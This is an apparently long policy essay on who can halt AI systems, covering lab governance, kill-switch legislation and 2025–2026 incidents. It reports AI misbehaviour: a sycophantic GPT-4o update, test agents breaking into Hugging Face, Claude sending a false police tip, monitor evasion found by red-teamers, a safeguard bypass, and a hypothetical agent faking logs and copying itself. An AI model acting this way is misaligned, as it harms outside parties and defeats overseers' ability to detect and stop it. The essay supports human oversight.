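Some false alarms are malicious. One British train operator recorded 219 deliberate misuses of passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its escalator stop buttons because it feared that pranksters would use them and injure riders. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator. It is better to punish bad faith afterwards than to hide the switch. London's railway byelaws,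 for example, allow a fine for using an emergency system "without reasonable cause", so people who make honest mistakes are not punished. Employers have even less reason to hide a switch, because it is easier to trace who used it at work.

False alarms raised in good faith still deserve attention. If the same reviewer stops the closures every Monday because of a reporting delay, the insurer should fix the report. People can also learn to ignore alarms after too many needless stops, as the staff at La Porte perhaps had.

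Retaliation often takes forms that are harder to identify than dismissal. The reviewer might get worse shifts, or miss a bonus because the pause lengthened the team's handling time. Legal protection is patchy. The US Supreme Court has upheld an employee's right to refuse work that they reasonably believe could kill or seriously injure them, but a wrongly closed claim would not qualify. California and Connecticut prohibit developers of the most advanced AI models from punishing safety staff who report serious dangers from catastrophic risks, though neither state's law was written for claims reviewers.

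The insurer therefore has to provide its own protection for people who stop the system. It could exclude hours when the system is paused from performance targets, and have someone outside the claims department check each year whether people who stopped the system later received lower ratings. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest keeping the names of people who challenge a decision out of the published summary, so that junior staff can object without repercussions. A supervisor could still see the names.

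### Powers that nobody uses

Even a secure official with ample evidence may hold back. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, which had been concerned about Credit Suisse for years. It used many of its powers but never the strongest, and in March 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend and its rival UBS agreed to take it over. FINMA said afterwards that it needed stronger powers, and it did lack some, including the power to fine banks. But a bank regulator's most drastic action can cause the panic it is meant to prevent, so the regulator may never feel comfortable taking it.

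People who can shut down a system should probably also have smaller powers that they use often. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, bank supervisors use their lesser powers a thousand times for every use of the strongest one. If an insurer could only shut down all its claims software, the head of claims would probably wait too long. Turning off one step of the claims process until noon is a much easier decision, and staff who have done it several times will be less nervous about a longer pause.

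An unused power to stop a system can also be a good sign, since the system may have had no serious faults, or people may have fixed problems early to avoid a stop. Counting stops doesn't distinguish these cases from fear or neglect. Frequent stops are just as ambiguous, since they may reflect alert staff or a badly built system. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore put more weight on how many decisions changed after a challenge, and want supervisors to record and review their decisions not to act.

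The insurer could ask for the same kind of note whenever the daily sample reaches its trigger and someone leaves the closing step on. That person would write down their name, their estimate of the chance that the fault is real, and the costs they counted. If they write "30 percent" and "$100 per complaint", the chief risk officer can see the next morning that the evidence was strong enough and that the calculation left out the claimants' losses.

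## Who holds these powers inside the leading AI laboratories?

If the insurer's claims software runs on a general-purpose model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, the insurer depends on that laboratory to correct or withdraw the model. All three publish policies on managing the dangers of their most capable models. These policies set out who approves a release, but mostly leave out who can order a running model shut down.

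### Who approves a release

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the "ultimate determination" on plans that depend on the company's Risk Reports. They do so under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone make biological weapons. The officer is in charge of the policy, and its current version has been in force since July. Every three to six months, in-house experts draft a Risk Report on the company's models, colleagues look for gaps in it, and the chief executive and the officer then approve it. Anthropic does not specify what happens if the two disagree.

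Anthropic's board of directors and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders that elects a majority of the board, normally receive the Risk Report after it is approved. They must approve it themselves only if "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other companies' models, plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. The extra check makes sense, because a company under commercial pressure will find that argument attractive. But Anthropic does not specify who judges whether the argument played a major role. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the policy's February rewrite, points out that Anthropic can use a Risk Report to signal that it considers the whole industry's risk unacceptably high, and still proceed.

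Since April, the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers (Anthropic 2026, log of changes). The reviewers receive the report after the chief executive signs it and have 30 days to comment publicly, so a model could be in use before they finish. The Trust's strongest power is indirect. The directors it elects could replace the chief executive, but that would be a slow way to stop a launch.

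Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model's most dangerous capabilities and recommends whether to release it. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. The same person appoints the group's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and can decide without consulting the group, which cannot "filibuster". The board may reverse a decision or order a different course. Anthropic's policy has no clause giving its board this power, although a company's board can usually overrule its chief executive anyway.

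In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with Californian and European law. The framework refers back to the earlier rules for decisions about deployment. For EU purposes, it has the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversee the most serious risks, but it doesn't specify whether those directors could keep a model out of Europe.

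Google DeepMind relies on committees. The February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* called for corporate governance bodies to approve the company's response when a model came close to a dangerous level of capability. It listed three internal councils as examples, but outsiders cannot tell from the list which one has the final word. One of these bodies also had to accept the safety case, a written argument that the safeguards were adequate, before a model's general release. A September 2025 revision extended such reviews to some large-scale uses inside the company.

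| Laboratory | Who recommends | Who decides on a release | Who can reverse the decision | Who can halt a running model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Staff who draft the Risk Report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, plus the board and the Trust in marginal-risk cases | No express power | Not specified |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designee | Board | Response teams "contain" incidents, but no named person has the power |
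| Google DeepMind | Staff who prepare the safety case | Corporate governance bodies, such as its councils | Not specified | Not specified |

### Power over a running model

Somebody at each laboratory can take a model offline, and internal plans may well name that person. Outsiders can't check this from the published policies.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions on development and deployment, which might include withdrawing a model, but the policy does not explicitly grant that power. Staff can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic promises to investigate and take "appropriate and proportional corrective action". If the report concerns the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. This protects people who raise concerns, but an employee who thinks a model is currently doing harm needs someone who can shut it down immediately.

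OpenAI counts the inability to shut down a model among the most serious risks it manages. Its response teams investigate incidents and "take action to mitigate and contain" them, but the *Preparedness Framework* does not specify whether a team may withdraw a model on its own authority or must first contact the chief executive. If a danger develops quickly, the framework allows staff to request an urgent review by the Safety Advisory Group, whose chair should coordinate an immediate response with the chief executive.

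In the same document, OpenAI gave "safety drills" a lower priority than continuously attacking its own models to find their weaknesses. Such attacks are useful, but they don't test whether the engineer on call at night can find somebody with the authority to shut down a model, as a drill like the insurer's would.

### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI had to withdraw an update soon after it adopted the *Preparedness Framework*. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users and encouraging their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI explained the failure on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

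The update had done well in automated tests. OpenAI had also run A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version while the rest keep the old one, and the users who got the update seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand before launch thought its behaviour felt slightly off. They worried mainly about tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-launch test that measured sycophancy.

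OpenAI therefore had to choose between relying on the good metrics and heeding the testers' impressions. It relied on the metrics, and later called this the wrong decision. In its account, OpenAI attributes the choice to "we" and doesn't name the people who made it.

The Safety Advisory Group probably had no formal role in this launch. The *Preparedness Framework* applies when a release could plausibly reach a new threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, and making a chatbot more flattering does not do that. OpenAI had also just removed persuasion risks from the framework because they did not meet its criteria for severe harm. The testers could object to the launch but could not block it.

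OpenAI handled the reversal better than the approval. By Sunday 27 April, it could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, staff reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults. The full update was in use for about four days. OpenAI could act without knowing why the model had become sycophantic because it had an earlier version to return to.

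OpenAI then said it would let problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, block a launch, even if they were hard to measure and the A/B tests looked good. This gives testers' doubts more weight, but someone else still decides whether a doubt is serious enough. Giving every tester a veto would go too far, since someone will dislike the tone of almost any update. A better rule might let any tester delay a launch for a few days while colleagues design a test for the suspected problem, which in April 2025 would have been less disruptive for OpenAI than the rollback was.

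### Whose job was it to connect the signals?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Perez, Hugging Face noticed the break-in and shut it down, but could not tell who was behind it. Four days later, OpenAI established that the intruders were its own agents.

OpenAI, which ran the agents, could have acted much earlier. Rosenbacke and colleagues, citing a UN scientific panel's account, report that the company's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

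OpenAI's published rules don't make clear whose job it was to investigate further. The company has one response plan for AI safety incidents and another for cybersecurity incidents. Under the first, once somebody identifies a potential incident, staff assess its severity and notify the right teams. But an engineer who sees odd traffic from a test may assume the network is misconfigured, fix it and move on, and then neither plan begins. The Safety Advisory Group was unlikely to catch what others missed, because it mainly reviews models before deployment, and these agents were still in testing.

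In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every training run or other use of a model with tools. The people who saw the traffic, the people who ran the tests and the people who monitored models could each have held one piece of the evidence, as the insurer's three teams did.

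Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that companies record the time between a first signal and an adequate assessment. A company could go further and give one named person a list of every unexplained event in its test environments, with a deadline for explaining each one or stopping the test. That person would need the authority to keep asking for explanations, but would not have to be the best engineer.

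### OpenAI's pauses and restarts

OpenAI's new monitoring rule, also from August, comes close to this. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't.

This is the clearest trigger in any of the laboratories' published documents, because it makes stopping the default when nobody is sure. If it had applied in May and the system had rated the traffic as a serious breach, the engineers would have needed a reason to let the tests continue. It still has weaknesses. Three teams share the duty, so each could wait for another to act. Half an hour is a long time for a fast system, as the Knight Capital case showed. The monitoring also adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models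 it covers.

OpenAI also paused work more broadly that summer. Immediately after the break-in, it stopped using its frontier models in research clusters for any work that could run code or use tools with access to the internet, and then decided case by case what could resume. It suspended reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. These pauses put the company at a considerable disadvantage in a competitive market, and they are evidence that a laboratory can stop itself.

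OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted its large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. OpenAI set those requirements and judged that it had met them. It did not name the person who ordered the pause or the restart, so the account is limited evidence about who holds the power.

OpenAI also moved quickly to release Astra, the model at the centre of these precautions. On 7 August it determined that Astra might have a critical level of cyber capability, meaning roughly that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. By 1 September the company had confirmed this and concluded that its safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on 3 September. Anthropic's rules give outside reviewers 30 days to comment, so a review under those rules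 that began on 7 August could have ended after Astra was on sale.

OpenAI also monitors Astra while customers use it, and automatically stops activity that looks unauthorised. Someone using ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may then have to review the action before the task continues. For software that connects to the model directly, the task stops. User review is convenient, but it leaves the decision to continue with the person who wanted the task done, who may not understand the risk.

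### Anthropic's false police tip

After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 records of its own evaluations. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work, including some sites belonging to US government agencies.

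In one of these cases, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic called the overall impact of the incidents minimal, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", as Fortune reported that month.

The delay is understandable but hard to excuse. People who run an evaluation look mainly at the model's score, which does not show whether the model sent a message to an outside website. The police had no reason to think an AI system had written to them, so they could not have raised the alarm. Only Anthropic could have noticed. Whoever approves a test with live internet access should therefore also have to check, within a day or so, everything the model sent out.

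Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension was broad but sensible, because the company could impose it with a single decision before it had traced every fault. But tests without the live internet are less like real use, so they may miss behaviour that appears only after release.

The approvals in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* were not designed to catch the false tip, which was far from catastrophic, just as the *Preparedness Framework* was not designed to catch a sycophantic chatbot. The laboratories have published the most about who decides in the rarest and most serious cases. Someone must also be responsible for the ordinary cases, but the public documents give little indication of who that is.

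### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Outsiders now see much more of this work than they did a year ago. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), several companies gave METR, an independent evaluator, access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. They also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. The companies approved which confidential information METR could disclose.

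In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it was giving six METR staff much the same access as its own employees. It compared them to the examiners who work full-time inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

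A delay could matter a lot if the laboratory releases the model in the meantime. The agreed scope matters too, because the May traffic might have fallen outside it. An evaluator testing a model's abilities has no particular reason to look at network logs.

Separate rules bar reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports from having a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there. Anthropic also does not want reviewers whose income depends entirely on it and similar companies. Reviewers may criticise the report and Anthropic's conduct as long as they leave out confidential details. Anthropic must commission a review only if a model passes its threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the report omits important information, or if the Trust asks for one.

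None of these roles comes with a published power to stop a training run, a release or a running model. Rosenbacke and colleagues wrote in October that they had found no laboratory that had described anyone outside the company who could stop anything. The evaluators' influence depends on whether they can convince the laboratory's managers in private or everyone else after publication.

Outside evaluators can still have considerable influence. In October, METR published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. In a three-week test, two researchers had found several ways for an agent to avoid OpenAI's monitoring. A company that ignored such a report would have trouble explaining itself after the next incident, but a report can only persuade a company that is willing to wait.

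### Should an outsider be able to stop a laboratory?

Rosenbacke and colleagues think Anthropic has borrowed only part of the bank examiner's role. A bank does not pay its examiner directly, so it can't cut off the examiner's pay after a disagreement. The examiner can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and the supervisor can ultimately take action, such as freezing a product. They contrast bank examiners with the auditors at Arthur Andersen, who earned millions from Enron while approving its accounts.

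They propose a team inside each laboratory that draws its pay from a fund to which all the laboratories contribute. A concern would go to a named senior manager, then to the board and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. At the end, a person who does not report to the chief executive could block three things:

- starting a training run above a set amount of computing power
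- releasing a model above a set level of capability
- letting autonomous agents operate outside a closed test environment

A contract would be enough to start the arrangement. New York's banks supervised one another by agreement through their clearing house before any law required it. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect the arrangement would eventually need legislation to last.

The main reason to give outsiders the power to stop a laboratory is that insiders have so much to gain from going ahead. OpenAI's chief executive chooses the advisers who assess a launch and then decides whether to take their advice. Anthropic accepts that no developer can keep the industry safe alone and expects that outside bodies governing all the leading developers would probably work best. Until such bodies exist, it commits to delaying its most capable models only if it has a clear lead, or if all its rivals have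 strong safeguards that it has yet to match, though it remains free to pause at other times. Unlike a contract with one laboratory, a stop that applied to every laboratory would remove the fear of falling behind.

Some people in the industry would leave the decision with the companies and have evaluators ask hard questions, as financial auditors do. The people who run a laboratory know its systems best and can act within minutes, while an outsider would first have to be told what was happening. The laboratory's leaders also answer to customers, courts and shareholders for the result. If a supervisor could have stopped a launch and didn't, the chief executive can blame the supervisor if it goes wrong, and the supervisor can no longer judge the decision neutrally. An outsider who loses nothing from a stop might also order one too readily or, like FINMA with Credit Suisse, never use the strongest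 power.

The argument from speed and knowledge is convincing for emergencies. If a model is causing harm at night, the engineer on call should not have to wait for a supervisor. The argument is much less convincing for a large training run or a launch, which a laboratory plans well in advance and can postpone without interrupting existing service. All three items on the list above are of this kind.

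But the same list would not have covered most of the incidents in this section. The GPT-4o update did not reach a new level of capability. OpenAI meant to keep its agents inside a closed environment, so it would not have asked anyone for permission to let them out. A supervisor with an employee's access might have recognised what the May traffic was, or might have missed it as OpenAI's engineers did.

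As part of their proposal, Rosenbacke and colleagues want each laboratory to publish a map of who holds each power, who can override that person, and who must hear about the override. This would take almost no effort and would fill in the last column of the table above.

A laboratory could also keep the power to stop work but share the power to restart it. After a serious incident, an outside evaluator would have to agree that the laboratory had met its own conditions before work resumed, much as the insurer's head of claims needs the model reviewer's agreement. This would not slow an emergency stop. Under this arrangement, someone from outside OpenAI would have checked the new safeguards before the large training run restarted on August 28, 2026.

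## Who can stop a model from outside the team that runs it?

Suppliers and governments already stop models that other people are using. The insurer could lose its claims model if the laboratory suspended its account or a government ordered the laboratory to withdraw the model. No outside evaluator can yet stop a laboratory's work.

### What a supplier can see

When customers reach a model through the supplier's servers, the supplier can block a single request, suspend an account or withdraw the model. Anthropic runs Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, with classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for attempts to use the model for hacking. If they block a request, a weaker model handles it instead. Anthropic also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, and acknowledges that this hurts its relations with customers.

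The supplier still sees only part of how its model is used. If the insurer's software sends each claim to the model for a score, the supplier could in principle see the file and the score, but not the rule that later closes the claim. Its usage policy could forbid closing claims without human review, but the supplier would have to rely on the insurer's assurance that it complies or wait for someone to complain.

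A supplier may know even less when its model is inside another company's product. Maven, a military targeting system from the software company Palantir, reportedly ran on Anthropic's Claude when the US-Israeli war on Iran began in February 2026. One strike in that war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. The Next Web reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in that strike. A supplier that can't find out whether its model was involved can't tell whether the customer followed the supplier's rules.

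Anthropic had already fought with the US Defense Department over those rules early in 2026, when the department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Anthropic sued. By late June, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) was describing "a bitter four-month standoff" between the company and the administration. A supplier can prohibit a use in its contract, but a large enough customer can retaliate or buy from a competitor. A threat to cut off an army during a war is also hard to carry out, because doing so could endanger people who depend on the system.

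A developer may be unable to shut down a model once a customer runs it on hardware the customer chose. Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses a model, retrains it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a rented data centre. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell, but the developer cannot turn off the resulting agent.

European law can also put the duty to act on a party that lacks the means to do so. A customer that modifies a system can take on a provider's duties while the original developer still runs the underlying model. Perez points out that the developer must then help the customer mainly with proving compliance, not with stopping the system.

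### The order to withdraw Fable and Mythos

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. It also released Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, but only to a small group of organisations working on cyber defence. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the Fable release several times and met no objection.

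On Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Nolan (2026), writing for Fortune, listed worries about cyberattacks and unauthorised Chinese access among the reported reasons for what the government did next. Friday then went as follows, in Eastern time:

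- Early in the day, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, an official told Axios.
- At 1 p.m., the government phoned and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", according to an Anthropic source.
- At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a written directive that took effect immediately.
- By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable.

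The written directive was an export control that required Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

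The government's letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Officials had described a bypass to the company only verbally, and it essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The technique had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic argued that applying this standard to every laboratory would halt new releases across the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

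The most serious item in Amazon's report was a demonstration of how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities. Anthropic later tested eight models, and all of them could produce it. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had read the report at Anthropic's invitation, also thought the government had overreacted. This is fairly good evidence that the bypass gave attackers little they didn't already have, although it comes from Anthropic and an expert it consulted.

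It doesn't fully answer the officials' other complaint. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the problem as isolated when it could have fixed it or paused access. Anthropic fixed the problem within three weeks, so a short voluntary pause might have worked as a compromise. Outsiders can't judge much more because the government has not published the directive or, as Perez notes, stated its legal basis.

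Access returned in stages, starting on 26 June, when the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a set of US organisations. On 30 June it lifted the controls, and Fable came back worldwide on 1 July. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had confirmed the change. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that a new classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised officials earlier access to future models and prompt warning of serious bypasses.

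Perez notes that the staged return depended on evidence that the problem had been fixed. But nobody had published the conditions for it in advance, so customers could not tell whether the models would be unavailable for days or months.

The same month, OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, under protest. An executive order signed shortly before the directive had stated that its section on frontier models should not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. But one person familiar with the Anthropic case told Axios the result was "a de-facto licensing regime", because companies would now be afraid to release a powerful model without the White House's approval.

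### Planning for the loss of a model

Most customers had no warning. Those who used Fable directly could switch to another Anthropic model that evening, probably with worse results. Those who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services waited longer to get it back, because Anthropic restored its own services first.

Replacing a model in a business process involves more than choosing another one. Suppose the employer's recruitment software rejects applicants who score below 60, and the replacement model scores the same people eight points lower. Unless someone changes the cutoff, the software will reject an applicant who would have scored 65 but now scores 57. The insurer's own rules also require a new approval for a replacement model, and the people who give approvals may be hard to reach on a Friday night.

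A continuity plan should therefore contain:

- a list of every process that depends on the model, including through software bought from other companies
- a backup model that the organisation has tested on its own tasks and approved for the same uses, with its own cutoffs and a working account
- a way to do the most important work without any model
- a method for finding jobs that agents left half-finished
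- the names of the people who can order the switch and approve the return
- contract terms on notice, refunds and access to stored data

The right backup depends on why the model disappeared. An older model from the same supplier would have been enough in June, but not if the supplier had closed the customer's account or gone out of business. A model from another laboratory would work in those cases, though a government could restrict every model above some level of capability. An organisation that runs a downloaded model on its own computers is the least exposed to sudden withdrawal, and for the same reason that model would be the hardest for outsiders to stop if it proved dangerous.

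June's order also raised the possibility of a company losing access to a model for only some of its staff. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. Such checks might have let American users keep access in June. But they are intrusive, and an employer should ask a lawyer about discrimination before giving employees different tools based on nationality.

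How much of this is worth paying for depends on the work. The insurer could put claims back in the reviewers' queue for a week and apologise for the delay. A hospital that uses a model to prioritise emergency patients needs a backup that works within minutes, and should occasionally use it for real work to check that it does.

### What governments can order

| Who | What they could order | When | Status in early December 2026 |
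|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | Suspension of foreign nationals' access to a model | National security grounds, with no published test | Used in June 2026 |
| US Secretary of Homeland Security | Restriction or shutdown of a large AI system | After an incident defined in the bill | Bill before the House of Representatives |
| State of California | Immediate shutdown | In an emergency | Recommendation |
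| European Commission | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of a general-purpose model | When enforcing the AI Act | In force |
| Head of any central agency in South Korea | Emergency shutdown | To prevent imminent harm to life or body | In force |
| State agencies in Vietnam | Suspension, recall or reassessment of a system | After a serious incident | In force |

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing outputs, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into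 Hugging Face.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but only on finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- conduct that nobody intended and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of damage
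- concealment by the system of what it can do, intends or has done from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

A company that received an order would have to preserve the model and its operating records, tell users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then verify this. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

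The bill's definition of an incident needs work. It excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI was testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so the power might not cover the case the sponsors cite. A court could reasonably find that the test ended when the agents got out, but Congress could settle this by adding a sentence to the bill. The loss-of-control clause might cover too much, because it sets no minimum harm. Read literally, it could cover a customer service agent that grants refunds nobody intended, although the Secretary's order would have to be proportionate.

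The sponsors also describe a wider power than the bill would grant. According to the press release *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), the Secretary could act against a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". Under the bill's text, the Secretary could act only after an incident had happened.

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their largest models down completely. On 18 September 2026, after the summer's incidents, he issued an executive order that revived parts of the bill (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The order called for recommendations but did not give anyone the power to shut down a model. *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026)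 named four people to advise on the recommendations.

*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes recommendations, released on 18 November, that are not yet law. They would require companies to have independently verified plans for shutting down their models and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

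Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to order companies to limit access to their general-purpose models, take them off the market or recall them. Refusing can cost a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, this power only covers what companies may offer on the market, and the EU AI Act has no procedure for using it within hours. The UK government has refused to create a kill switch power, and the country had no binding AI statute as of July.

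### Seven instruments out of forty

Perez examined forty laws, treaties, standards and company policies on AI, and found a binding requirement about halting an AI system in only seven: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese rules, two South Korean laws and Vietnam's AI law. Perez counted a requirement if it let a public authority order a halt, made a private company carry one out, or required a built-in means of halting.

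The figure makes the law look more limited than it is. Nine of the 40 are technical standards or company commitments, which are not legally binding. Another 13 are US state laws on companion chatbots, which all deal with the same problem. Counting those 13 as one would make the result seven out of 28. Perez also leaves out laws that were not written for AI, such as vehicle codes and the export rules behind the June order.

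Of the seven laws, only the EU's, one of Korea's and Vietnam's provide for stopping an AI system while it runs. In the EU, the deployer and the people overseeing the system are responsible for stopping it, and no public authority can press the "stop" button that providers must build. Under the California law, a provider must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer alters the system so that it can no longer label its content as AI-generated. Other customers' copies keep running. The Chinese rules mainly concern illegal content and unsafe services, and the regulator usually orders a suspension only after a company has refused to correct the problem.

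South Korea's emergency power has the clearest trigger because it depends on danger to people, not on the company's judgement. Its weakness is that the head of any central agency may use it, so in an emergency each could expect another to act. Perez considers Vietnam's law the most complete because it gives developers, providers and the state separate duties after a serious incident.

US states have focused on incident reporting. Under California's and New York's laws on the most advanced models, a company must alert an authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Neither law gives that authority the power to stop the model.

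### Would a government switch work?

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers want kill switches without making clear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. The House bill names one official to use them and partly specifies what they would shut off. It is weakest on when a shutdown would be justified, because of the gaps in its definition of an incident. It also sets no expiry date for orders and no conditions for turning a model back on. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) also raises concern about what happens to businesses that depend on a model when it is ordered to be shut down. The bill requires the Secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the general rules, but does not repeat that requirement for emergency orders.

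Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could currently stop an escaped AI system quickly and lawfully by cutting its electricity. Officials might not know which building the system was in, and their legal powers are uncertain. If companies did not cooperate, the realistic option would be a court order, which takes time. The researchers think current proposals focus on who should make the decision and neglect how anyone would carry it out.

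The researchers treat cutting the electricity as the last of six steps, after monitoring, revoking the system's credentials, shutting down the model, closing the data centre and cutting its network connections. The June episode went no further than the third step. Anthropic disagreed with the order it received but took both models offline within about five hours. The Brown University finding therefore matters most when the developer refuses to act or has lost control, as in the researchers' example of the retrained cyber agent. That agent sends its owner false logs, so for weeks nobody knows it needs to be stopped. Cutting the power would also fail if the agent could copy itself elsewhere faster than officials could find it.

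The bill's supporters argue that these situations are why the rules should exist beforehand. Lieu wants the federal government to have "the clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models", according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). Supporters can also point to a September poll, cited by Klaassen and Frazier, in which six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity.

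Supporters have a better argument in what happened in June than in that poll. The government showed that it can cut off a model worldwide in one evening without publishing its reasons. Under the House bill, officials would have had to identify a covered incident, report to Congress and face a deadline for reconsidering the order. Using Amazon's technique to find a few known software flaws would not have qualified. But the bill leaves export controls as they are, so an official who could not meet the bill's test could still send a letter like the one Anthropic received.

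## How often are harmful systems stopped, and what is missing when they are not?

Anthropic took Fable and Mythos offline about five hours after the government's written order, but most AI systems in the public record of harms kept running. Perez studied 1,213 incidents and found that nothing stopped the system in 972 of them, or about 80 percent.

### What counts as a stop

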